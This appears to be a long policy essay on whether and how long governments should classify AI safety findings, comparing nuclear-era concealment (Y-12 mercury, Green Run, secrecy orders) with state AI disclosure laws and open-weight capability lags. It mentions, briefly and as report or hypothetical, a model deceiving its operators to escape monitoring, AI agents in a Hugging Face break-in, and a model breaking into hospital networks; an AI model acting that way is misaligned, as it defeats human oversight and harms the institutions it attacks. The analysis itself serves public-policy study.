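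The department took six months to declassify an inventory that it had kept from the town for six years. This suggests that the weapons secret in it no longer needed much protection by 1983, two decades after the lithium work had ended. The inventory may never have been formally classified. The plant's own histories call it "formerly classified", but Salem Press reports that it was labeled "business confidential", which would have protected a company's information rather than the nation's. If Salem Press is right, officials may have relied on the weapons program's reputation to discourage questions about the inventory.

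William Wilcox, who led Union Carbide's investigation of the losses in 1983, later defended the plant's staff in the Y-12 National Security Complex's *Union Carbide’s Last 20 Years in Oak Ridge* (2013). He wrote that biologists realized only around 1970 that bacteria in lakes and streams turn ordinary mercury into methylmercury, which builds up in fish and poisons people who eat them. He added that dozens of commercial plants had discharged as much mercury as Y-12 or more, though into larger rivers. This defense is reasonable for the 1950s but not for 1970 to 1983, when the staff knew about the creek and scientists understood the danger from fish. Officials could have told people not to eat the fish without revealing how much lithium the plant had made.

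The harm the mercury did to people is hard to measure, partly because of the secrecy. According to *Off-Site Exposure*, a health survey of residents after the disclosure found mercury in hair and urine below the levels associated with known health effects. But by then most of the discharges had been over for 20 years. CDC's *A Little History Lesson about Toxic Releases and the Oak Ridge Reservation* (2012) concluded that children and pregnant women could at times have been exposed to harmful amounts, and that too little information survives to judge parts of the 1950s and 1960s. The workers had the heaviest exposure. *A Study of the Health Effects of Exposure to Elemental Mercury*, which followed up on them, found that exposure was associated with results on a test of hand-eye coordination but not with dementia. Many of the most exposed workers had already died or dropped out, so the study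 may have missed some of the damage.

The same pattern occurred at other plants. At Rocky Flats, which made plutonium parts for bombs near Denver, residents did not learn that plutonium had spread beyond the fence until independent scientists tested the soil after a fire in 1969. At the Savannah River plant in South Carolina, the contractor listed 30 significant reactor incidents in a 1985 internal memo, and the public first heard of many of them when Congress released the memo in 1988.

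### Was secrecy the cause?

The weapons complex had several other features that could explain these cases, and most of them were present at the same time.

One reason is that the AEC both made weapons and decided how safely to make them. An agency that must meet a production target and police itself will be tempted to go easy on itself. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 and gave civilian reactors an independent regulator, but the weapons plants went to an agency that still largely policed itself, and they had no outside safety board until 1988. This conflict of interest matters most for the Green Run. Parker's staff had authority over when the plant could process fuel, and the release broke Hanford's own limits for contamination on plants and animals, but no one outside the program could object.

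Officials were also in a hurry. Some people called the lithium project a second Manhattan Project. The Harvard Crimson's *US Failed to Reveal Radiation Hazards* (1989) reports that in October 1948 an AEC advisory committee discussed plutonium particles escaping from Hanford and decided not to recommend a temporary shutdown while engineers fixed the problem. Urgency helps to explain why officials accepted such hazards, but not why they were still hiding the plutonium injections in the 1970s.

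The government covered nearly all of the costs and legal liabilities of contractors such as Union Carbide and General Electric, so an accident would not have cost them much. This arrangement probably had a more important effect on the Atomic Energy Commission, which had to pay the claims. Its insurance staff reviewed medical reports before release until at least April 1949. In 1948 they warned that a study of blood changes in ten Los Alamos workers could have "a shattering effect on the morale of the employees". Contractors were sometimes more cautious than the government. During the war Du Pont, which then ran Hanford, proposed a practice evacuation, but General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, refused because it would have broken the project's security.

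The plants also escaped environmental law. In 1949 hardly any law limited what the government could release. Congress passed the Clean Water Act in 1972 and a hazardous waste law in 1976, but the Department of Energy argued that the Atomic Energy Act exempted its weapons plants from the hazardous waste law. Two environmental groups sued over Y-12 after the mercury disclosure. In *LEAF v. Hodel* (1984), a federal court in Tennessee ruled that the hazardous waste law applied to the plant and that the department had discharged pollutants without the permits the Clean Water Act required. The hazardous waste law already allowed the president to exempt a federal site in the paramount interest of the country, and that exemption could protect real secrets.

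The exemption probably helped keep the mercury pollution hidden. A state inspector who could demand samples and permits in 1977 would have had a good chance of finding mercury in the creek, regardless of how the inventory was labeled. But the exemption cannot have caused most of the pollution, because the main discharges stopped in 1963, before either law existed.

Officials also kept secrets because they distrusted the public. In 1949 the military began testing radioactive dust and pellets as weapons in the Utah desert. Officials told President Truman in a briefing that the risk was "negligible", but warned that people might react badly because they did not understand radiation. The scientist who led the safety panel worried that uranium prospectors with Geiger counters would find the site. He and the Army's Chemical Corps proposed announcing the tests, but more senior officials refused.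 A supporter of secrecy could argue that a panic might have stopped work the country badly needed in a dangerous arms race. The Advisory Committee accepted that such an argument could sometimes be legitimate, but wanted a high standard for it because it lets officials hide the things citizens most need to discuss.

### Cases that separate the causes

Since the causes usually came together, the most useful cases are those in which one was missing.

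In 1947 advisers told the Atomic Energy Commission that the risks of wartime were "no longer appropriate". Staff at the Hanford plant let fuel cool for longer and installed scrubbers, and by 1949 they had cut daily iodine emissions to a thousandth of their wartime peak. They did this in secret and without an outside regulator, so people inside a secret program can find a hazard and greatly reduce it. But the farmers downwind still weren't told what they had already been exposed to.

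The Navy's nuclear reactor program complicates the case against secrecy. Its designs are classified and it largely regulates itself, yet it reports that in thousands of reactor-years of operation it has never had a reactor accident, or a release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment. Several things may explain the difference from the weapons plants. Crews live close to the reactors, so an unsafe design endangers the Navy's own people first. Submarines and aircraft carriers need to visit foreign ports, which might turn them away after an accident. The program also publishes yearly figures on workers' radiation doses and on monitoring in the harbors its ships use, while keeping the designs secret.

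However, the Navy's record rests mostly on its own claims, and outsiders can't check the classified files for omissions. In 2008 the Navy disclosed that the submarine USS *Houston* had been leaking small amounts of radioactive water for about two years, including during visits to Japan. To the Navy's credit, the amounts were tiny and it announced the leak soon after finding it. But the case also shows that a small leak can go unnoticed for a long time even in a careful program.

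Companies have also hidden hazards without classification. In 1959 a doctor at the Chisso chemical company in Minamata, Japan, fed the factory's wastewater to a cat, and it developed the same symptoms as local people who had eaten fish from the bay. The company kept the result secret and went on discharging mercury until 1968, and thousands of people were poisoned. The commercial mercury plants that Wilcox described also hid hazards without classification, as did the AEC in the case of the Los Alamos blood study. The Advisory Committee found that officials elsewhere told researchers to keep unclassified information from the press.

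| Case | Classified? | Who policed safety? | What happened to the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium injections | Yes | The bomb program, then the AEC | Concealed for decades |
| Green Run | Yes | The AEC and its contractor | Concealed until 1986 |
| Y-12 mercury | Yes, by most accounts | The AEC and its successors | Concealed until 1983 |
| Hanford's routine iodine after 1947 | Yes | The AEC and its contractor | Greatly reduced, but concealed from residents |
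| Naval reactors | The designs, but not the monitoring results | Mostly the program itself | Apparently well controlled, by the program's own account |
| Minamata | No | The company, with weak government oversight | Concealed for about a decade |

Classification was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for concealment. Its main effect may have been to make concealment last longer. Chisso kept its secret for about ten years, while the Green Run stayed secret for 36. The comparison is imperfect because people in Minamata were visibly ill and demanding answers, whereas nobody in Washington State could see or feel the iodine. But classification also took away the usual ways of finding out. The people at risk could not sue over a release they had never heard of, and a regulator who accepted that the data were secret stopped asking.

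### Conditions under which secrecy became concealment

None of the conditions below was enough by itself, and not all of the three main cases met every condition. Each condition comes with a question someone could ask about a classified AI testing program.

1. The officials who decided what to keep secret would have paid for the hazard or taken the blame for it. *Do the officials who classify AI test results also approve, buy or promote the models?*
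2. Lawyers, insurers or public relations staff had a say in what to release. *Does anyone review AI findings for embarrassment or legal risk before deciding whether to classify them?*
3. A single document held both the secret and the warning, and nobody separated them. The Y-12 inventory was like this, and so is the report on the hospital test. *Does someone have to write an unclassified warning for the people at risk whenever a classified test reveals a hazard?*
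4. No outside body with power over safety could demand the data or take its own measurements. *Can a regulator see the results, and can independent researchers test the same models?*
5. Stopping to fix the hazard would have delayed something the government badly wanted. *Would a bad result hold up a model that an agency or the military is waiting for?*
6. The secrecy had no end date, so it lasted until an outsider asked for the right document. *Does the secrecy end unless someone justifies keeping it, and can the public at least learn which records exist?*

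## Can the government classify what a private AI company discovers?

The government usually can't classify a discovery that a company made with its own money, on its own computers and without using classified information. Executive Order 13526 covers only information that the government owns, controls, produces or has someone produce for it. Stronger laws apply to nuclear weapons data and patent applications, but most AI findings are neither. A company can lose this freedom by testing its models with the government or signing a nondisclosure agreement. It can also hide a hazard on its own.

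Private companies ran the nuclear weapons plants too, but as government contractors. An AI developer owns its model, sells it to the public and keeps its own records of how the model behaves. The developer will often learn about a dangerous capability before any agency does.

### When a company's finding falls under the executive order

The White House order defines information as "any knowledge that can be communicated", so the order can cover what an engineer knows as well as what she writes down. It doesn't define "control", the vaguest of the required links to the government.

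Suppose the developer in the hospital case builds its own copy of a hospital network and discovers that its model can break in. If an official can show that disclosing the finding would damage national security, whether the government can classify it depends on how the developer found out.

| How the finding arises | Can the government classify it? |
|---|---|
| The developer runs and pays for its own test | No |
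| An agency pays the developer to run the test | Yes |
| The developer and an agency test the model together in a government laboratory | Yes, at least the agency's results |
| An agency tests the model and tells the developer the result | Yes, and the developer's notes on it carry the same marking |
| The developer runs its own test and sends the results to an agency | Perhaps the agency's copy, but probably not the developer's original |
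| Britain's AISI tests the model and shares the results with Washington in confidence | Yes, the copy that Washington holds |

A contractor, licensee or grantee that produces information it believes needs classifying must also protect it and promptly send it to the right agency, which has 30 days to decide. A developer could therefore have to stay silent for a month before any official has classified anything. The rule isn't expressly limited to work done under the contract, which could confuse a company that sells models to both the military and hospitals. But the general limit applies, so the agency couldn't lawfully classify what the company learned from unrelated work.

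The fourth row of the table may matter most under Executive Order 14409. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the secret threshold. A developer that asks could receive a classified answer, and then couldn't tell its customers what it said. If the developer later published its own tests of the same weakness, it might have to show that it hadn't relied on the government's results. Records dated before the government's test would help show this.

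The law is least clear when a developer sends its own results to an agency. President Carter's 1978 classification order barred officials from classifying the product of private research unless it drew on classified information or the government acquired a proprietary interest in it. Obama's order has no equivalent sentence in its rules on what officials may classify. An agency could argue that it now controls any knowledge in its files, but then a company could lose the right to describe its own product by emailing the agency a report. A court would probably reject that reading.

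British results could be easier to classify than American ones, because the order presumes that unauthorized disclosure of information a foreign government gave in confidence would damage national security. Officials can also classify a compilation of unclassified facts if it reveals something the separate facts don't. For example, they could classify a compilation showing that every leading developer's models share a weakness, though each developer could still publish the facts about its own models.

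### Does the Atomic Energy Act already cover AI?

Restricted Data is the main exception to these limits, because it is secret no matter who produces it. Someone who communicates it with "reason to believe" that it will be used to injure the United States can go to prison. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop anyone who is about to break the law.

Zhang and Henderson argue that the Act already applies to some AI systems. Their argument works like this:

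1. A model that works out a weapon design from public sources may still be communicating Restricted Data. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed a bomb on paper using only public information, and by their account the government classified his work.
2. The developer may have had reason to believe that the data could cause injury, especially if it had publicly warned about nuclear risks. Anthropic warned in October 2024 that such risks were getting substantially closer.
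3. The Energy Secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could therefore subpoena the developer to examine the model's outputs.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can filter the model's answers, so perhaps only the answers would be secret. Nobody can reliably filter the answers of an open-weight model, so the model itself might be secret. The government would then have a reason to seek a court order blocking its release, since it couldn't recall the model afterwards.

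The argument for liability is fairly strong when a model produces a correct, detailed weapon design that the government has never declassified. Zhang and Henderson see "a high chance" of liability even when a model combines public sources. That seems too confident. The Act excludes declassified data, so a model that only repeats declassified physics communicates nothing restricted. A general warning about nuclear risk is also far from enough to establish reason to believe that a particular answer will help an enemy.

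The law could also discourage testing. A developer that asks its model difficult questions about bomb design may end up with Restricted Data in its logs, while one that never asks can say it knew of no problem. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and guidance, partly because small developers lack the informal contacts that large ones have. They also question whether restricting information is the right approach if ordinary people can use models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets.

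None of this would let an official classify the hospital finding, which has nothing to do with nuclear energy.

### Why *The Progressive* settled so little

Only one court has tested the government's power to stop a private author from publishing Restricted Data. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren temporarily blocked Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb on March 9, and decided on March 28 that the government had justified a preliminary injunction. He acknowledged that, as far as he knew, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way.

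Warren thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and get a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he didn't consider it a do-it-yourself guide, because making the bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. The physicist Hans Bethe had told the court that the public literature didn't reveal the design ideas in the manuscript. Warren concluded that the article contained vital concepts he couldn't find in public sources, and he also gave weight to Morland's skill in putting the pieces together.

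He also had to explain why the case differed from the Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court in 1971 let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War. He gave three reasons: the Papers described events at least three years old, the government had shown little more than possible embarrassment, and no specific statute had prohibited publication, whereas the Atomic Energy Act did.

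No higher court reviewed Warren's reasoning. In September 1979, while the appeal was pending, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. The injunction had kept the secret for only about six months. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on October 1, and the magazine published the article in November. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, writes that Warren's opinion still provides precedent. However, other judges are free to ignore it because it is a preliminary ruling by a single trial judge.

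Warren's reasons would do little to help the government stop an AI developer from announcing that its safeguards had failed. No statute makes such a failure secret, and announcing it might mostly cause embarrassment. Warren found "no plausible reason" why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. Hospitals don't need the details of an exploit either, but they do need to know that a model can break into their networks.

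### Secrecy orders on private inventions

The government has a more routine power over private ideas through the patent system. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the head of an interested agency can decide that disclosing an invention would harm national security. The Commissioner for Patents must then issue a secrecy order, as the Patent Office explains in the Federal Register (2025). The order withholds the patent and bars the inventor from disclosing the invention. It generally lasts a year, but the government can renew it.

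At the end of September 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in effect, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The Patent Office issued 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before. Most orders cover inventions that the government sponsored. Officials call the others "John Doe" orders, which apply to private inventors without government support. These made up 76 of the 674 new orders from 2020 to 2024, with none in 2024. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that the government hasn't released its current criteria, so the public doesn't know which technologies qualify.

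*The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1980) found that the system received very little scrutiny. The military's patent board had requested more than 41,000 secrecy orders in 40 years, and no court had ever reviewed whether one was appropriate. President Truman's 1950 declaration of emergency had let the government keep orders in force until 1979 without reviewing them. Inventors could claim compensation, but the Defense Department had received only 29 claims since 1945, and the committee called the right "more illusory than real".

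The committee also found that secrecy orders could stay in effect after the information they covered was declassified. In 1963 the Patent Office put a secrecy order on a company's radar-absorbing tiles. The Air Force declassified the tiles in September 1970, partly because destroying 27,000 pounds of classified scrap would have been difficult and expensive. But the secrecy order stayed in effect until February 1975, even though the company had told the Air Force about possible commercial uses.

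These orders apply to patent applications, so they probably won't cover many AI safety findings. A test showing that a model's refusals failed, for example, isn't an invention. A developer that devised a new method for finding software flaws might receive an order if it sought a patent, but it could instead keep the method as a trade secret. Either way, hospitals might not learn about the method.

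### The First Amendment objection

A court order or secrecy order that stops a private company from publishing its own finding is a prior restraint, meaning the government forbids speech in advance instead of punishing it later. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) thought John Doe orders might be particularly vulnerable to this objection, but knew of no inventor who had raised it in court.

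In 2014, Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, a couple who had developed a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles, sued the government over secrecy orders it had put on their work. They sued partly on First Amendment grounds. The government lifted the orders and paid them $63,000 before a judge could decide the First Amendment question, so the case left other inventors with no ruling to rely on.

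The best reply to the objection is Warren's argument about unequal risks. Wrongly stopping the article would damage a basic right, but a later court could correct that mistake, whereas wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war, which nobody could undo. The same reasoning might apply to a protocol for a dangerous virus. It is weaker for the hospital exploit, which loses most of its value once the software maker releases an update, and it hardly applies to a statement that the refusals failed. The argument can also justify too much, since almost any technical article might contribute to a disaster through a long enough chain of events. Warren himself accepted a fairly long chain, in which another country would still have had to build the weapon.

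It is also unclear how far the First Amendment protects AI models themselves. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that it protects computer source code because programmers use code to exchange ideas. People don't exchange ideas by reading the billions of numbers in a trained model, so a company releasing one would have a weaker First Amendment claim than a company publishing a report about it.

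The government can often avoid this argument by getting a company to sign an agreement. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to let the agency review his writing, and took the profits from a book he had published without permission. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information. A developer isn't a CIA officer, but a judge would probably still enforce nondisclosure terms it signed in return for government testing. Such terms could restrict AI companies more than any of the secrecy laws. The law firm Ropes & Gray advises developers to examine them before joining a testing program.

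### Does private ownership make concealment less likely?

Private ownership removes some obstacles that kept nuclear hazards secret. A developer can publish its own records without asking anyone to declassify them, and its customers, victims and rivals can publish what they know. In the nuclear weapons complex, by contrast, a town that wanted to know about mercury contamination needed a document the government controlled.

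The disclosures after the Hugging Face break-in are the best example. The attack took place in July 2026, and OpenAI and its outside evaluators had published reports by August 26. OpenAI could let the evaluators study its agents' transcripts because the transcripts were its own records. If it had run the same test under contract for an intelligence agency, the transcripts could have been classified, and the evaluators would probably have needed clearances. Hugging Face could still have disclosed the attack, but it couldn't have explained what the agents were trying to do.

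OpenAI delayed telling the Australian government about an incident involving the online portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. A company can delay disclosure like this without classifying anything, and it may have an innocent reason, such as wanting to finish its investigation first. But officials can't check a system for damage or warn its users until they know about the problem.

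Private companies are also free of several rules that bind officials. A developer doesn't have to set an end date for its secrets, and no one can use the Freedom of Information Act to request its internal files. The ban on classifying information to prevent embarrassment doesn't apply to companies either. Lawyers may also encourage silence. The law firm Ropes & Gray tells companies that share data on software flaws through the government's clearinghouse to consider that courts might later subpoena it. This is ordinary legal advice, but the Atomic Energy Commission's insurance staff had similar worries about lawsuits when they reviewed medical reports.

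Private ownership therefore makes it easier for a company to disclose a hazard, but gives it little reason to do so. The Hugging Face case had a victim outside the company, which made silence harder. If a developer discovers in its own laboratory that its model's refusals are weak, there may be no victim yet and nobody to ask questions. The danger is greatest when the developer wants to protect its sales, a government agency wants to keep using the model, and an agreement between them gives both a respectable reason to stay silent.

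### When a state requires disclosure and Washington forbids it

State laws now require some developers to disclose safety information. California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to summarize their risk assessments when they release new models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

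Suppose a federal agency tests a model in a classified laboratory and tells the developer that, during ordinary use on the agency's network, the model deceived its operators to escape monitoring. California may want a report, but the developer can't lawfully discuss classified facts with a state official who lacks a clearance. Even if the official had a clearance, the executive branch would have to decide that she had a need to know. If the two duties really conflict, the developer has to follow federal law.

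SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents where necessary to protect national security, public safety, its cybersecurity or its trade secrets, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the redaction and the reason for it as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between the developer and a federal agency, or where federal law overrides it.

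The exception for contracts is the most worrying because a developer helps write its own contracts. It could agree to broad nondisclosure terms and then tell California that it wasn't free to report. The word "strictly" should limit the exception to cases where the developer can't obey both the contract and the reporting requirement, but a state attorney general would have trouble checking this if the contract or the incident was classified. The redaction rule has a similar problem, since the developer makes the first judgment about what national security requires.

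SB 53 also covers a limited range of incidents. Most of its categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The attack that cost the hypothetical hospital $20 million would probably not count if no patient was hurt. The state keeps incident reports confidential and publishes only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027. So even if the federal government classified nothing, the hospital might never learn what the developer had reported.

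New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Legislators amended it to follow California's law more closely, and it appears to allow redactions on similar grounds, including national security. Its deadline is shorter than California's, which makes a conflict more likely because a federal agency may need more than three days to decide what a developer can say. Illinois's SB 315 covers similar duties, so a developer could have to settle what it can report with three states at once.

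Zhang and Henderson think the Atomic Energy Act may give the federal government exclusive authority over the risks of nuclear information, which could invalidate part of a state law on AI and weapons. That could prevent a state from demanding the details of a model's answers about bomb design. The argument is much weaker if the state asks only whether the developer tests for nuclear risks, because the answer contains no Restricted Data.

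A developer could avoid most conflicts by writing its state reports only from its own logs and keeping the government's findings in separate files. Federal agencies could help by giving the developer an unclassified statement of the date, the type of incident and the people at risk whenever they share a classified result. But the state reporting duties may not last. Ropes & Gray notes that a December 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to challenge state AI regulations, and that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a single national standard. If Congress overrode the state laws without creating a federal duty to report, developers could again decide whether to disclose many of their most serious incidents.

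## How long would an AI secret last, and when should its classification expire?

The fact that a frontier model can do something dangerous is probably worth keeping secret for less than a year. Open-weight models trail the best closed models by roughly four to seven months, and after that anyone can download a model with similar abilities. The details of a particular attack can stay dangerous for much longer. The ordinary limits on classification are 10 and 25 years, far too long for most capability findings. A better rule would end the secrecy after a specific event, such as a software update or the release of an equivalent open-weight model, and would require someone other than the original classifier to approve any extension.

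### How quickly open-weight models catch up

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Moonshot in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored slightly higher, at 153.5.

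These scores are imprecise. Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which overlaps with the range for GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the LessWrong forum, compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understated the gap between open-weight and closed models by almost a factor of two, although part of the difference may be because outside companies run the open models badly. The true lag could therefore be closer to eight months, the top of the range in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025.

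AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* is the most relevant evidence for the hospital test. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. AISI also ran each model ten times on its simulated 32-step attack on a company network. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months. Open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 had trailed by six to ten months.

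AISI is less confident in the result from the long simulations because it has only a few of them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It can't predict whether open-weight models will soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in cyber ability in April 2026.

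Later evidence doesn't show the gap closing further. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, trailed by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026), Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known security flaws. But Z.ai had trained the model specifically for this kind of work, and a good score on one benchmark doesn't establish general ability.

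All these figures estimate how long it takes for a capability to become available to anyone. A rival government might get it sooner by building its own closed model or stealing one. Public availability could also take longer if the few companies that release the strongest open-weight models stopped doing so. Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3 for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, a short delay, but one that shows these companies can choose to wait.

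### Why nuclear secrets lasted longer

Scarce material slowed the spread of nuclear weapons even after the ideas had spread. The physicist Klaus Fuchs spied for the Soviet Union inside the Manhattan Project, and from August 1945 the Soviets could also read an official American account of the work. They still took four years to test a bomb, partly because they had to find uranium and build reactors to make plutonium. Quist reports in *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information* that a Department of Energy review concluded in 1997 that classification "may delay, but cannot prevent" a country's first nuclear weapon. Classification can make more advanced weapons much slower and more expensive to develop.

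The government's record of releasing nuclear information follows this pattern. By the department's account, it had declassified all the basic science by 1953 and everything about civilian nuclear power by 1959. But it had released only about half of its information on separating uranium isotopes by 1989 and on weapons technology by 1993. Officials could release the physics early because a country that knew it still had to make the material.

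Training a frontier model also takes a scarce resource, huge numbers of advanced chips. But once one company trains a model and publishes it, everyone else can copy it for almost nothing, which was never possible with enriched uranium. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models.

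### Which secrets stay dangerous

The hospital test produces several secrets that would last very different lengths of time. The finding that a model can break into a weakly defended network is of little use to attackers once they can download a model that does the same. Keeping the finding secret after that would mostly mislead hospitals about the danger they face.

The flaw in the remote-access software stays dangerous as long as hospitals run the old version, no matter how many AI models exist. Some users are slow to install updates, so Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after it ships a fix, according to *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). But better models shorten the life of this sort of secret too, because an attacker with a capable open-weight model might find the flaw without help.

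A pathogen protocol could stay dangerous for decades, and a technique for getting dangerous work out of a model may become more dangerous with time. While the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can watch for the technique and block it. Once a similar open-weight model exists, an attacker can use the technique on a private copy that nobody can monitor or withdraw. An official who declassified everything about a test as soon as an equivalent open-weight model appeared would therefore release the technique just as it became more dangerous.

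### When classification ends now

Under Executive Order 13526, classification of ordinary national security information ends like this:

1. The official who classifies the information looks for a specific date or event after which it will no longer be sensitive. "When the software maker releases an update" would qualify.
2. If the official can't identify an earlier date or event, classification ends after ten years, unless the information is sensitive enough to need up to 25.
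3. An official with the power to classify can later extend the period, up to 25 years from the document's origin. The order doesn't require this to be a different official.
4. Records of permanent historical value lose their classification automatically at the end of the year in which they turn 25, even if nobody has reviewed them.
5. Agencies can exempt some information at 25 years, and much narrower categories at 50 and 75, if an interagency panel approves.

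The exemptions at 25 years include information that would help someone make weapons of mass destruction, and information about current vulnerabilities in infrastructure relating to national security. They would cover a pathogen protocol and perhaps an unrepaired flaw in hospital software. Declassification doesn't guarantee publication. Someone may still have to request the record, and the agency could withhold it on other grounds, such as commercial confidentiality.

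Restricted Data has no automatic declassification date. The U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data* requires the government to decide "from time to time" what it can publish without undue risk, and to keep the rest under continuous review. This information is classified without an official's decision, so there is no decision date from which to count ten years. The government also has a reason to avoid a fixed date, because a bomb design that is obsolete by American standards could still be very useful to a terrorist group or a country without nuclear weapons.

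The same problem affects nuclear information that officials have moved out of this category to make it easier for the military to use. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which Congress created to advise the president, proposed treating such records like any others once they are 25 years old. Secrecy News' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as “Restricted Data”* pointed out that Congress would have to change the law first.

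These periods are extremely long compared with the lag between closed and open-weight models.

| Period | At a four-month lag | At a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 30 lags | About 17 lags |
| 25 years | 75 lags | About 43 lags |

Suppose the laboratory classifies its finding about the model's abilities for ten years, starting in January 2027. If the lag is four months, anyone can download an equally capable model by May 2027, and the finding stays classified for another nine years and eight months. Nobody can predict the lag that far ahead, but even if it grew to two years, the finding would stay classified for eight years after an equally capable model became available.

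### How well the expiry rules work

Officials often set shorter periods. infoDOCKET's *NARA's Information Security Oversight Office Releases 32nd Annual Report to the President* (2012) states that agencies set a limit of ten years or less in 70 percent of their original classification decisions in fiscal year 2011. But the figure is old and excludes derivative decisions, which far outnumber original ones.

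In more recent inspections, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the classification system from the National Archives, found errors in 34 percent of the 161 classified documents it examined in fiscal year 2024. The most common error was a missing list of sources, but some documents had the wrong classification period. According to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), inspectors also found fault with eight of the nine classification guides they read, including one that didn't properly specify when information should be declassified. These samples are small, but a mistake in the guide for AI tests would carry over into every report that followed it.

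Anyone can ask an agency to review a particular record for declassification. Under ISOO's *Appeal Procedures for the ISCAP* (2026), the requester can go to the interagency panel if the agency hasn't answered within a year, or hasn't decided an internal appeal within 180 days. A year is already three lags. In fiscal year 2024 the panel decided 14 appeals, closed 44 without a decision, received 34 new ones, and had about 1,200 waiting. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take more than 20 years even with no new appeals. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) reports that most cases take many years. One that the panel decided in 2024, numbered as a 2014 case, concerned American involvement in Laos in 1961.

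Agencies cause much of the delay. More than half of the panel's cases reached it because an agency missed a deadline, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*.

When the panel reaches a decision, it usually releases at least part of the document. Of the 33 documents it reviewed in fiscal year 2024, it released 20 in full and six in part. This suggests that agencies often keep records secret for too long, though experienced requesters probably choose cases they expect to win.

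People inside the government had less success. Only one challenge from someone with authorized access reached the panel that year. It came from the NSA, which would also classify many AI findings. The panel upheld the classification but told the agency to mark more precisely which portions were secret. The report on the hospital test would need the same precise marking. One case is too few to show how often such challenges succeed.

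Even the 25-year limit can be hard to meet. In its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), the Public Interest Declassification Board complained that important records about the attacks of September 11, 2001, were still classified as their deadlines approached. The records include a summary of intelligence on al-Qaeda and 17 interview transcripts that the 9/11 Commission had wanted released. The board saw the difficulties as a sign of wider problems in the system and called for modernization and more resources.

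### How officials planned the release of atomic information

The United States has planned to release very dangerous information quickly before. During World War II, General Groves had the physicist Henry Smyth write a general account of the Manhattan Project. The government released the Smyth Report on August 11, 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima.

Smyth and Richard Tolman, one of Groves's scientific advisers, wrote rules for what the report could include. Information had to meet at least one condition in each of these groups:

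- **Value.** It was important for understanding the project, or was of real scientific interest and likely to help American scientists.
- **Existing knowledge.** Competent scientists generally knew it already, or could work it out from what they knew and from the fact that the project had succeeded.
- **Risk.** It had no real bearing on making bombs, or a small group could discover it within a year. The group would have 15 scientists, at most five of them senior, in a well-equipped college laboratory.

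The rules excluded the actual construction of a bomb.

The condition about 15 scientists is the most useful one for AI because it replaces a vague worry about sensitivity with an estimate of how long competent people with modest resources would need to discover the secret. An official deciding whether to classify an AI finding could ask whether a small team using the best open-weight model could reproduce it within a few months. The official could also have a team try it, which Tolman could not do.

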